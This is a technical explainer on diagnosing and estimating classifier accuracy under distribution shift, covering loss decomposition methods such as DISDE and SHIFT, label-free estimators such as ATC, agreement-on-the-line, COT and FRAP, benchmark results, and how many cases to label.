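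If domains are the units of interest, each should count equally in the overall accuracy. Otherwise, a hospital with ten times as many images as another gets ten times the weight, although each provides only one observation of how the model performs at a new hospital.

### A reporting form

The form below combines these results with the details of the shift. The example entries describe an imaginary pneumonia classifier tested on samples of equal size from three new hospitals.

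| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adult chest X-rays at hospitals outside the training network |
| Type of shift | New scanners (covariate shift); pneumonia in 10% of images instead of 5% (label shift) |
| Distance from training data | 20%, 35% and 60% of the way from floor to ceiling; Fréchet distance, independent encoder, ceiling set by hand X-rays |
| Model selection | 20 settings, chosen on training hospitals only |
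| ID accuracy | 91% |
| OOD accuracy by domain | 88%, 86% and 78%; mean 84% |
| Spread | Standard deviation 5.3 points between hospitals, 0.8 points between five seeds |
| Worst group, from a list fixed in advance | Portable X-rays at the third hospital: 66% (132 of 200 correct; 95% interval 59% to 72%) |
| Errors at the chosen threshold | Misses 25% of patients with pneumonia; false alarms for 15% of those without |
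| Calibration | ECE 0.03 on ID data and 0.12 on OOD data; overconfident |

The evaluator should also publish the prediction, confidence, correct label, domain and known groups for every test case, if privacy allows. Readers can then recalculate the average for their own mix of patients and weighting of errors, or check a group the evaluator did not think of.

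## Tracing a loss of accuracy to its cause

Suppose the pneumonia classifier errs on 14% of patients at the training hospital and on 31% at a new one. The remedy depends on the cause. If the new hospital treats kinds of patients who were rare in the training data, the developers need more varied training images. If similar images have different correct labels at the two hospitals, more images from the old hospital won't help, and the developers need labels from the new hospital or a missing variable that explains the difference.

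### Splitting the loss into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) to estimate how much each cause contributes. Let r_P(x) be the model's expected loss on input x if the label follows the training distribution P, and r_Q(x) the same if it follows the test distribution Q. Comparing r_P with r_Q on the same inputs shows the effect of a changed relation between input and label. This is possible only for inputs that occur in both datasets, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

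s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

They then move from P to Q in three steps, changing either the inputs or the relation at each one:

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + (E_S[r_Q] − E_S[r_P]) + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q])

| Step | A large value means | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, from P to S | The inputs that both datasets share are harder than typical training inputs | Give such inputs more weight in training |
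| Relation, within S | The model does worse on the same inputs under the new labels | Label data from Q, or add a missing variable |
| Inputs, from S to Q | The model does badly on inputs that are common in Q but rare or absent in training | Collect and label more of these inputs |

For example, suppose there are two types of patient, a and b, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in the training data and 0.3 and 0.7 in the test data. The classifier's error rate for a is 0.10 in both, while its error rate for b rises from 0.30 in training to 0.40 in the test. For type a, pq/(p + q) is 0.8 × 0.3 / 1.1 = 0.218, and for type b it is 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.156. Dividing both by their sum gives shares of 0.584 and 0.416 in S.

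| Shares of a and b | Error rates | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (0.8, 0.2) | Training | 0.140 | |
| Shared (0.584, 0.416) | Training | 0.183 | +0.043 |
| Shared (0.584, 0.416) | Test | 0.225 | +0.042 |
| Test (0.3, 0.7) | Test | 0.310 | +0.085 |

The total rise is 0.17. About three quarters of it comes from the new mix of patients and a quarter from the changed relation.

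The same loss can be split in other ways. Changing all the inputs first and then the relation would attribute 0.10 to the inputs and 0.07 to the relation. Changing the relation first would attribute 0.15 to the inputs and 0.02 to the relation. The relation became less favourable only for type b, so the loss attributed to it depends on whether type b makes up 20%, 42% or 70% of patients when the relation is changed. A claim such as "25% of the loss is concept shift" therefore needs to include the method used to calculate it.

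*Shapley values* remove the dependence on order by averaging each cause's effect over all possible orders, which here gives 0.125 for the inputs and 0.045 for the relation. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses them to divide a drop in performance among more than two causes, but the evaluator must know which variables influence which and have recorded all of them. When Zhang and colleagues moved a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from the Midwestern to the Southern United States, they attributed 29.5% of the rise in its Brier score to a change in patients' ages that they had partly introduced on purpose.

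### Estimating the shared distribution with a classifier

With real data, an evaluator rarely knows p(x) and q(x). Cai and colleagues avoid estimating them by training a domain classifier. For equally large datasets, the procedure is:

1. Record the model's loss on labelled examples from P and Q that it did not train on.
2. Train the domain classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that input x came from the test data.
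3. Weight each example from P by π(x) and each example from Q by 1 − π(x).
4. Compute the weighted average loss for each dataset, dividing by the total weight. The results estimate E_S[r_P] and E_S[r_Q].
5. Subtract consecutive averages to get the three terms, and repeat on resampled data to get standard errors.

In the example, π is 0.3/1.1 = 0.27 for type a and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for type b. Weighting the training shares by these values gives 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.218 and 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.156, as before. The examples with substantial weight in both datasets are those that the classifier can't confidently place. If the test data make up a share α of all examples, the weights become

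w_P = π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)]

w_Q = (1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)]

Cai and colleagues recommend applying the domain classifier only to examples outside its training data and checking that its average probability is close to the test data's share of all examples. They also tried other definitions of S and found that the choice usually mattered little, although a version with a hard cut-off was sensitive to where they put the cut-off. In the example, using the smaller of p(x) and q(x) would change the terms only slightly, to 0.04, 0.04 and 0.09.

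### Employment, age and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that use 2018 census data to predict whether a person has a job, and on models that classify land use in satellite images. The table gives the accuracy lost at each step, in percentage points.

| Case | Inputs, P to S | Relation | Inputs, S to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
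| Employment, trained only on people up to 25, tested on everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, trained on too many people up to 25, tested on everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, trained with DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Most of the loss came from the changed relation between the recorded features and employment, with a standard error of about 1 point. Cai and colleagues had created this shift by leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The decomposition could not have identified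 education as the missing variable, but an analyst who saw the result would have known to look for a missing variable before paying for a large new dataset.

In the two age experiments, DISDE correctly attributed almost all the loss to the inputs. For the model trained only on people up to 25, adding data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, reweighting the existing data alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The choice to reweight would not have been clear from the table alone, because the step from S to Q still accounted for most of the loss. Cai and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. Counting the older people in the training data would be a more direct way to decide whether reweighting is possible.

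DANN is a training method that makes a network's representations of training and test images hard to tell apart. It did no better than ordinary training on the later satellite images. To find out why, Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to each network's representation instead of the raw image. With DANN, the change in inputs accounted for 1.7 points of lost accuracy, down from 7.4, but the change in the relation between representation and label now accounted for 5.3. Matching the representations had moved the loss from one cause to the other, a risk that the earlier bounds on OOD error implied.

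A rise in error can also mean that the new cases are harder for any model. To separate this from a failure to generalise, Cai and colleagues calculate *regret*, the model's loss minus that of a reference model trained on the population being tested. They compared an employment model's results on people aged 25 or under and people aged 18 or over. The model was least accurate on the shared group, aged roughly 18 to 25, whose employment is hard to predict because some are still studying. Accuracy was higher on all adults than on this group, but so was regret, which means the model was further from the achievable performance.

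### Searching for the groups that lost most

Decomposing the average loss of accuracy can miss a large loss in a small group, or a case where new inputs reduce accuracy in one group and a changed relation between inputs and labels reduces it in another. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SHIFT to look for such groups. The evaluator first sets the smallest group worth finding, such as 5% of cases, and the smallest loss that matters, such as 5 points of accuracy.

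The first stage tests two hypotheses: that no group of this size lost more than the tolerance because the inputs changed, and that none did because the relation changed. SHIFT uses part of the data to propose a group. For a changed relation, the group is all cases whose predicted loss has risen by more than the tolerance. SHIFT then tests the group on the rest of the data, because a group can appear to exceed the tolerance by chance in the data used to find it.

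If the first stage finds a harmed group, the second looks for variables that could explain the loss. For each variable or set of variables, it tests the hypothesis that a shift in these alone accounts for the loss in every group, to within the tolerance. SHIFT flags the variables if the test does *not* reject this hypothesis. With little data, the test rejects few hypotheses, so SHIFT can flag too many variables. Singh and colleagues treat the flagged variables as candidates for an expert to examine.

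In one simulation, the relation changed for 7.8% of cases while overall accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the harm in 56% of the simulated datasets, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of distribution change. SHIFT still missed the harmed group in the other 44%, so a negative result is weak evidence that no group was harmed.

Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to two real losses of accuracy. A model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana. The data covered 3,166 people in Nebraska and 12,000 in Louisiana, with 34 features. SHIFT found that accuracy had fallen by 19.4 points in a group making up 50.6% of the Louisiana cases, and flagged demographic variables as a possible explanation. Updating the model only for this group, using only those variables, raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748.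 Retraining it for everyone, using all variables, raised the AUC to 0.730. The 95% intervals overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update could be due to chance.

The other model predicted unplanned readmissions and moved from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The datasets had 7,468 and 6,515 cases, respectively, and 27 features. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points, but it fell by 15.4 in a group with 41.8% of the new hospital's cases. The variable that SHIFT flagged most strongly, for both kinds of shift, was the number of emergency department visits. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals' data had been extracted differently for this variable. After they corrected it, which required no new patients or new training method, the test no longer found a significant loss from changed inputs.

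### Overlap, missing variables and labels

All these attributions depend on overlap between the datasets. If a domain classifier separates them almost perfectly, as one did for the NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs, nearly all the weights in DISDE are close to zero. An estimate that relies on 50 of 10,000 images is about as uncertain as one from a sample of 50. Cai and colleagues advise inspecting the classifier's probabilities and leaving out any column that only identifies the dataset. With no overlap, the decomposition is invalid, but Chen and Xia's concept-shift measure can still compare labels between similar inputs. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) shows that methods that swap models between datasets can also mislead, because a swapped model's errors on unfamiliar inputs can look like a changed relation even when the relation is the same.

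The result also depends on which variables the data contain, as the missing education column showed. This problem is worse for images and text, because the analysis usually relies on a representation of them. For the same satellite images and labels, the estimated loss from a changed relation was about 0 points with one network's representation and 5.3 points with the other's. For text, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two sources of error. The text may lack relevant facts, such as who wrote or labelled it, or the model's representation may omit relevant facts that the text contains.

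A single pixel or coordinate of a representation is also not a useful explanation for a loss of accuracy. When Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to online comments, the first stage found a group for which a toxicity classifier was less accurate on comments that mentioned women. The second stage needs meaningful variables, so instead of running it, they described the group using a language model and their own reading. The group's comments about women more often discussed politics and race, but no statistical test supports this as the cause.

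Medical images can allow a more specific analysis if the evaluator knows how they were made. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to separate the effects of scanners and annotators on models that outline brain lesions. When the annotators changed, differences in annotation contributed 7.4% to the loss of performance and differences in the images contributed 1.6%. When the medical centre changed, the figures were 2.6% and 6.5%. The pattern is plausible, but the standard deviations ranged from 5.8% to 9.1% and the data came from only 53 patients.

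DISDE and SHIFT both need labels from the test data, though usually fewer than training a new model would take. Singh and colleagues recommend groups of at least 100 cases, so 500 labelled cases are too few to search for groups smaller than 20% of the data. Some methods need no labels but do not explain a loss of accuracy. For example, *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) traces a change in a model's average prediction, such as a higher rate of loan approvals, to changes in the mix of applicants. This cannot show whether the new approvals are mistakes. Finding that out may take months because, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, a lender learns of a default only long after making the loan.

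## Estimating accuracy when test labels are missing

A lender that waits years to learn which loans default, or a hospital that has radiographs but no diagnoses, may still need to know how accurate a model is on its new data. Several methods estimate this accuracy from the model, labelled held-out data from the training source and the unlabelled new inputs.

### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

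In an earlier example, two hospitals had identical radiographs but opposite codes for pneumonia, so a model that was 100% accurate at one was 0% accurate at the other. The model's answers and confidence were the same at both, so an accuracy estimate based only on these would also be the same at both, and would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points at one of them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even an evaluator who knows the full training distribution and the full distribution of new inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the shift allow just one P(y|x) for that data. If they allow two, some classifier has a different accuracy under each.

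Two standard assumptions can lead to different accuracy estimates for the same images. Suppose a classifier predicts pneumonia exactly when an image shows an opacity. At the training hospital, half the patients have pneumonia, and an opacity appears in 80% of them and 10% of the others. The classifier's accuracy there is therefore 85%, and 45% of all images show an opacity. At the new hospital, only 24% of images show one.

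| Assumption | What stays the same | Implied share with pneumonia | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 89% of patients with an opacity have pneumonia, and 18% of those without | 35% | 83.5% |
| Label shift | 80% of patients with pneumonia have an opacity, and 10% of those without | 20% | 88.0% |

We cannot tell from the images which row is right. Most estimation methods assume that P(y|x) is unchanged, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* points out. That paper studies the harder case in which the population changes and some of the recorded data are also faulty.

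### Reading accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate is *average confidence*, the mean of the highest probability the model gives to any class. If this mean is 78% on the new data, the predicted accuracy is 78%. A second method uses the change in average confidence. If the model was 80% accurate on held-out data with an average confidence of 86%, its confidence has fallen by 8 points, so the predicted accuracy is 80 − 8 = 72%. This method corrects for overconfidence already present on the held-out data, but not for overconfidence that grows with the shift, as it did for the blood cell classifiers.

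Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which works in three steps:

1. Give each held-out case a score, such as the model's confidence or the negative entropy Σ p log p of its predicted probabilities, which is higher when the probabilities are concentrated on one class.
2. Find the threshold that leaves a share of held-out cases below it equal to the model's error rate on them.
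3. Apply the same threshold to the new data. The share of new cases below it is the predicted error rate.

To apply average thresholded confidence (ATC) to a model that errs on 20% of held-out cases, the evaluator picks the confidence threshold that leaves 20% of those cases below it. If 35% of the new cases fall below that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 65%. The cases below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong. However, ATC relies on the number of wrong answers above the threshold still matching the number of right answers below it.

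ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the mix of cases changes. Suppose a metal marker points to the right diagnosis in 80% of held-out images and to the wrong one in 20%. The model is right and confident on the first group but wrong on half of the second, so its error rate is 10%. ATC therefore sets its confidence threshold so that 10% of the images, the least confident half of the second group, fall below it. If the marker misleads in 60% of the new images, the error rate rises to 30%, and 30% of the images fall below the threshold. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is correct in a similar setting with one relevant and one spurious feature. They also show that it overestimates accuracy if the strongest values of the relevant feature disappear from the new data.

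In their experiments, ATC's estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 points for natural shifts from ImageNet and 2.7 points for satellite images. The estimates were much worse when the test data contained new subgroups of known classes, as when a model trained on golden retrievers has to recognise huskies as dogs. On one such dataset, Nonliving-26, ATC was off by 18.3 points and the average confidence method by 29.9.

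### Agreement between models

Another estimate of error is the rate at which two networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds disagree. When their answers differ, at least one is wrong, but the estimate misses errors they share. In Garg and colleagues' tests on Amazon reviews, this estimate was off by 17.9 points, compared with 1.6 for ATC.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used agreement without assuming that it equals accuracy. They compared how often pairs of networks agree on ID data with how often they agree on OOD data. When the networks' accuracies followed a line on the probit scale, the agreement rates also did, with nearly the same slope and intercept; otherwise, the agreement rates did not follow a line. For satellite images, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163, and the agreement line had a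 slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121.

The evaluator can therefore fit the line without OOD labels:

1. Collect several networks trained on the same data and measure how often each pair agrees on ID and on OOD inputs.
2. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a line.
3. If the points lie close to the line, put a network's ID accuracy into it to predict its OOD accuracy.

On the example line used earlier, with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5, a network with 84.1% ID accuracy has a predicted OOD accuracy of 65.5%. A more elaborate version also uses the agreement rates of the network under test. For networks h and h′ and slope a, it sets

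average probit of their OOD accuracies = probit(OOD agreement) + a × [average probit of their ID accuracies − probit(ID agreement)]

Suppose both networks have 84.1% ID accuracy and agree on 88.5% of ID inputs but only 69.1% of OOD inputs. The right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.32, which corresponds to an average OOD accuracy of about 63%. This is lower than 65.5% because the pair agrees less often on OOD data than the line predicts. Three or more networks give enough such equations to solve for each network's accuracy.

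This version's estimates were off by 1.3 points on satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2, compared with 1.5 and 1.1 for ATC. On the hospital tissue images of Camelyon17, the agreement points did not follow a line (R² = 0.23), and the error rose to 5.5 points, though ATC's was 11.9. An evaluator with only one model can use checkpoints saved during its training instead of separate networks. Baek and colleagues did this with an average error of 2.2 points on a repeat of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The slopes matched only for neural networks, not for methods such as random forests.

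Agreement points that do not lie on a line are a useful warning sign, which can be checked without labels. This check cannot detect a change in the labelling rule, because the networks would agree just as often if the new hospital recorded every sick patient as healthy.

### Matching predictions to expected labels

*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance to explain why average confidence is optimistic. The error that average confidence predicts is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and its own most likely labels, and any other set of labels would be at least as far away. The paper's method, *confidence optimal transport* (COT), replaces the model's own labels with labels in the proportions of the training data.

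Suppose a model predicts pneumonia probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for four new patients. It classifies all four as healthy with an average confidence of 80%, so average confidence predicts an error of 20%. Half the training patients had pneumonia, so COT has to assign "pneumonia" to two of the four. The total mismatch is smallest if it picks the patients with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, whose mismatches are 0.8 and 0.6. The other two contribute 0.1 each, so the predicted error is 1.6/4 = 40%. If none of the four has pneumonia, every prediction is correct, and COT's error estimate is too high because of the label shift.

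A variant, COTT, sets a threshold on these costs, as ATC does on confidence. On Nonliving-26 with unfamiliar subgroups, COTT was off by 10.5 points and ATC by 16.6. For some shifts in that dataset, ATC predicted an error of about 10% when the true error was close to 100%. On Civil Comments, where the label proportions change, COTT was off by 4.7 points and average confidence by only 1.5. Lu and colleagues state that the method requires label proportions to stay the same.

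*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) applies the idea to radar detectors, using the label proportions of the training data as the reference. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, including when the proportions of the detector's predicted labels had drifted from the true ones.

### Discounting confidence far from the training data

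A model can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, therefore add a distance check to ATC:

1. For each held-out case, compute the average distance to its 25 nearest training examples in the model's last representation before the answer.
2. Take the 99th percentile of these averages as the cut-off, preferably a separate one for each class.
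3. Count a new case as correct only if its confidence is above ATC's threshold and its distance is below the cut-off for its predicted class.

In the ATC example, 65% of the new cases were above the confidence threshold. If 10% of all new cases are above it but too far away, the predicted accuracy falls to 55%.

Roschewitz and Glocker tested this on 13 image tasks, with 18 to 259 models per task. The median reduction in estimation error was 27% relative to COT, 30% relative to ATC, and 13% relative to a stronger version of ATC with separate thresholds for each class. Distance to the nearest neighbours worked better overall than the Mahalanobis distance.

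The check can only lower an estimate, so it helps when the original method is too optimistic. If a new scanner moved every image far from the training data in a direction that the model's final step ignores, the check would predict an accuracy of 0% although no answer had changed. Roschewitz and Glocker accept that estimates can be too low under extreme shifts, but argue that underestimating accuracy is safer than overestimating it. The check also needs held-out data that represent the training distribution well. On wildlife photographs, where some classes were missing from those data, the check raised the estimation error from 7.2 to 9.1 points.

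### Borrowing information from other shifts or models

Most later methods use information from outside the model under test. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use CLIP as the outside source. They rescale CLIP's probabilities to match the tested model's level of confidence, then average the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to the more confident model. They then apply an ATC-style threshold to the tested model's agreement with this average.

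They compared this method, FRAP, with older ones in 18 settings. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true error rates.

| Method | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between two networks | 14.9 |
| Change in average confidence | 12.7 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| ATC | 8.5 |
| COT | 7.7 |
| COTT | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |

FRAP gave the most accurate estimates in 6 of the 18 settings. It was off by 2.1 points on natural shifts from CIFAR-10, where ATC was off by about 12, but it was off by 12.4 points on handwritten digits, where average confidence was off by 2.0. Using an outside model helps only if that model is accurate on the subject, and one trained on general web images may be inaccurate on radiographs. The comparison left out the distance check, so it doesn't show whether Roschewitz and Glocker's gain would hold against newer methods.

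An evaluator with labelled data from several earlier shifts can instead learn how accuracy changes with a measure of shift. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains such a predictor on many labelled test sets and adapts it to a new model in a few steps. This approach may be less reliable if the next shift is of a different kind. Garg and colleagues fitted a line between the change in confidence and accuracy on familiar subgroups, then used it to predict accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The fit reduced the error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC, which used no labelled shifts, had an error of 10.2 points.

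### ODP-Bench on synthetic and natural shifts

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from artificial corruptions. ODP-Bench, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, is a broader test of ten methods on 29 datasets, with 1,444 trained models. Six of the methods are ATC, the change in confidence, agreement on the line, COT, COTT and the Dispersion Score. A seventh, neighbourhood invariance, measures how often the predicted label stays the same when the evaluator slightly alters an image. The other three compute a score from the model's outputs. COT ranked the CelebA models almost in reverse order of accuracy.

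For each dataset, Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. Earlier studies often compared only models of the same architecture and reported correlations above 0.95. ODP-Bench mixes architectures, which is harder but closer to a real choice between models. The table shows the four methods with the best overall results.

| Test data | Shift | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement on the line | COTT |
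|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruption | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New collection | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PACS | Style | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Terra Incognita | New cameras | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
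| Waterbirds | Worst group only | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CheXpert | Worst group only | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

Nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C. None did on either wildlife dataset, and at most one did on each of the three subpopulation datasets. However, the methods did not always do better on synthetic shifts than on natural ones. Only two exceeded 0.7 on a corrupted version of a smaller ImageNet, while nine did on the natural backgrounds of NICO++.

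Yu and colleagues suggest that the subpopulation failures come from confident errors. For example, models trained mostly on blond women confidently label blond men as not blond. The methods worked reasonably well on single categories of PACS, which supports this explanation because those categories are also subgroups but have no strong spurious feature.

High correlations can also make a method look better than it is. Miller and colleagues had already found that ImageNet accuracy almost completely determines accuracy on ImageNet-V2, so choosing models by ID accuracy would probably work about as well there as ATC, but ID accuracy isn't among the ten methods. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how close the estimates are to the true accuracy, so a method that overestimated every model by 20 points could still have a correlation of 1.

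### Ranking models with training-domain data alone

Sometimes the evaluator has no data from the new source at all. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, rank models by how consistently they respond to images of the same patient. They take 2,000 pairs of consecutive radiographs from the same patient and 2,000 pairs from different patients, all from NIH. For each pair, they compute the squared distance between the model's two sets of predicted probabilities. The score is

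STAMP = 1 − (average for same-patient pairs) / (average for random pairs)

If the average is 0.05 for pairs of images from the same patient and 0.20 for pairs from different patients, the score is 0.75. A high score means that the outputs vary much more between patients than between two images of one patient. For ordinary photographs, pairs from the same class replace pairs from the same patient.

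Mahbub and Biswas scored 44 chest X-ray models and compared the resulting ranking with the models' AUC on four other datasets. The last column ranks the same models by their AUC at NIH, which needs no new method.

| Test data | Rank correlation, STAMP | Rank correlation, AUC at NIH |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.844 | 0.887 |
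| RSNA (pneumonia only) | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 |

Ordinary ID performance was therefore at least as good a guide on three of the four sets and on average. Mahbub and Biswas attribute the low figure for RSNA to its single class, and STAMP's correlation rose to 0.663 when they computed the score from the pneumonia output alone. ATC and agreement on the line averaged only 0.380 and 0.320, even though both used images from the new sources. The comparison may be unfair to these two methods, since they predict accuracy rather than AUC.

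STAMP may still add information beyond ID accuracy. Its correlation with OOD performance was 0.536 after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for each model's size and AUC at NIH. For 27 ImageNet models tested on five photograph datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.905 to 0.984, and from 0.662 to 0.949 after they controlled for ImageNet accuracy. Their theory assumes that the labelling rule is the same for ID and OOD data and that the shift is limited. The score only ranks models, so a STAMP of 0.75 does not predict an accuracy of 75%.

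Other measures computed from training-domain data have a similarly modest advantage. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) used such measures to pick the network whose accuracy dropped least between the training data and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst, the best measure scored 0.13, ordinary validation accuracy 0.18 and random choice 0.39. The intervals for the best measure and validation accuracy overlap. A network with a small drop can also still have low accuracy on the corrupted images.

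### When to label a sample instead

A label-free accuracy estimate is good enough when a mistake would do little harm and labels will be collected later. For example, it can help a hospital decide which of twenty clinics to check first, or notice a possible drop in accuracy between yearly audits. The estimate is more trustworthy if the same method has already matched accuracy measured with labels under the same kind of shift.

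The evaluator should label a sample before deciding whether to deploy a model. Labels are also necessary if the definition of the label may have changed, if the new data contain unfamiliar groups, or if two estimation methods disagree substantially. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share a false assumption.

For a 95% margin of error of five percentage points, the number of labelled cases is

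n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

where p is the expected accuracy. This gives 139 cases for an accuracy of 90%, 246 for 80% and 385 for 50%, which is the safe choice if the evaluator has no idea what to expect. The cases must be independent and a random sample of the new data. A sample of only the least confident cases would make the model look worse than it is.

Even a much smaller labelled sample can be about as accurate as the methods above. FRAP's estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. If the true accuracy is 80%, measuring accuracy on about 24 randomly chosen labelled cases gives the same average error, and the estimate stays valid even if the labelling rule has changed.

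Estimating error rates separately for each class requires more labels. If the model detects about 80% of pneumonia patients, the evaluator needs 246 patients with pneumonia to estimate that percentage to within five points. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the evaluator would have to label a random sample of about 2,460 radiographs to find that many.
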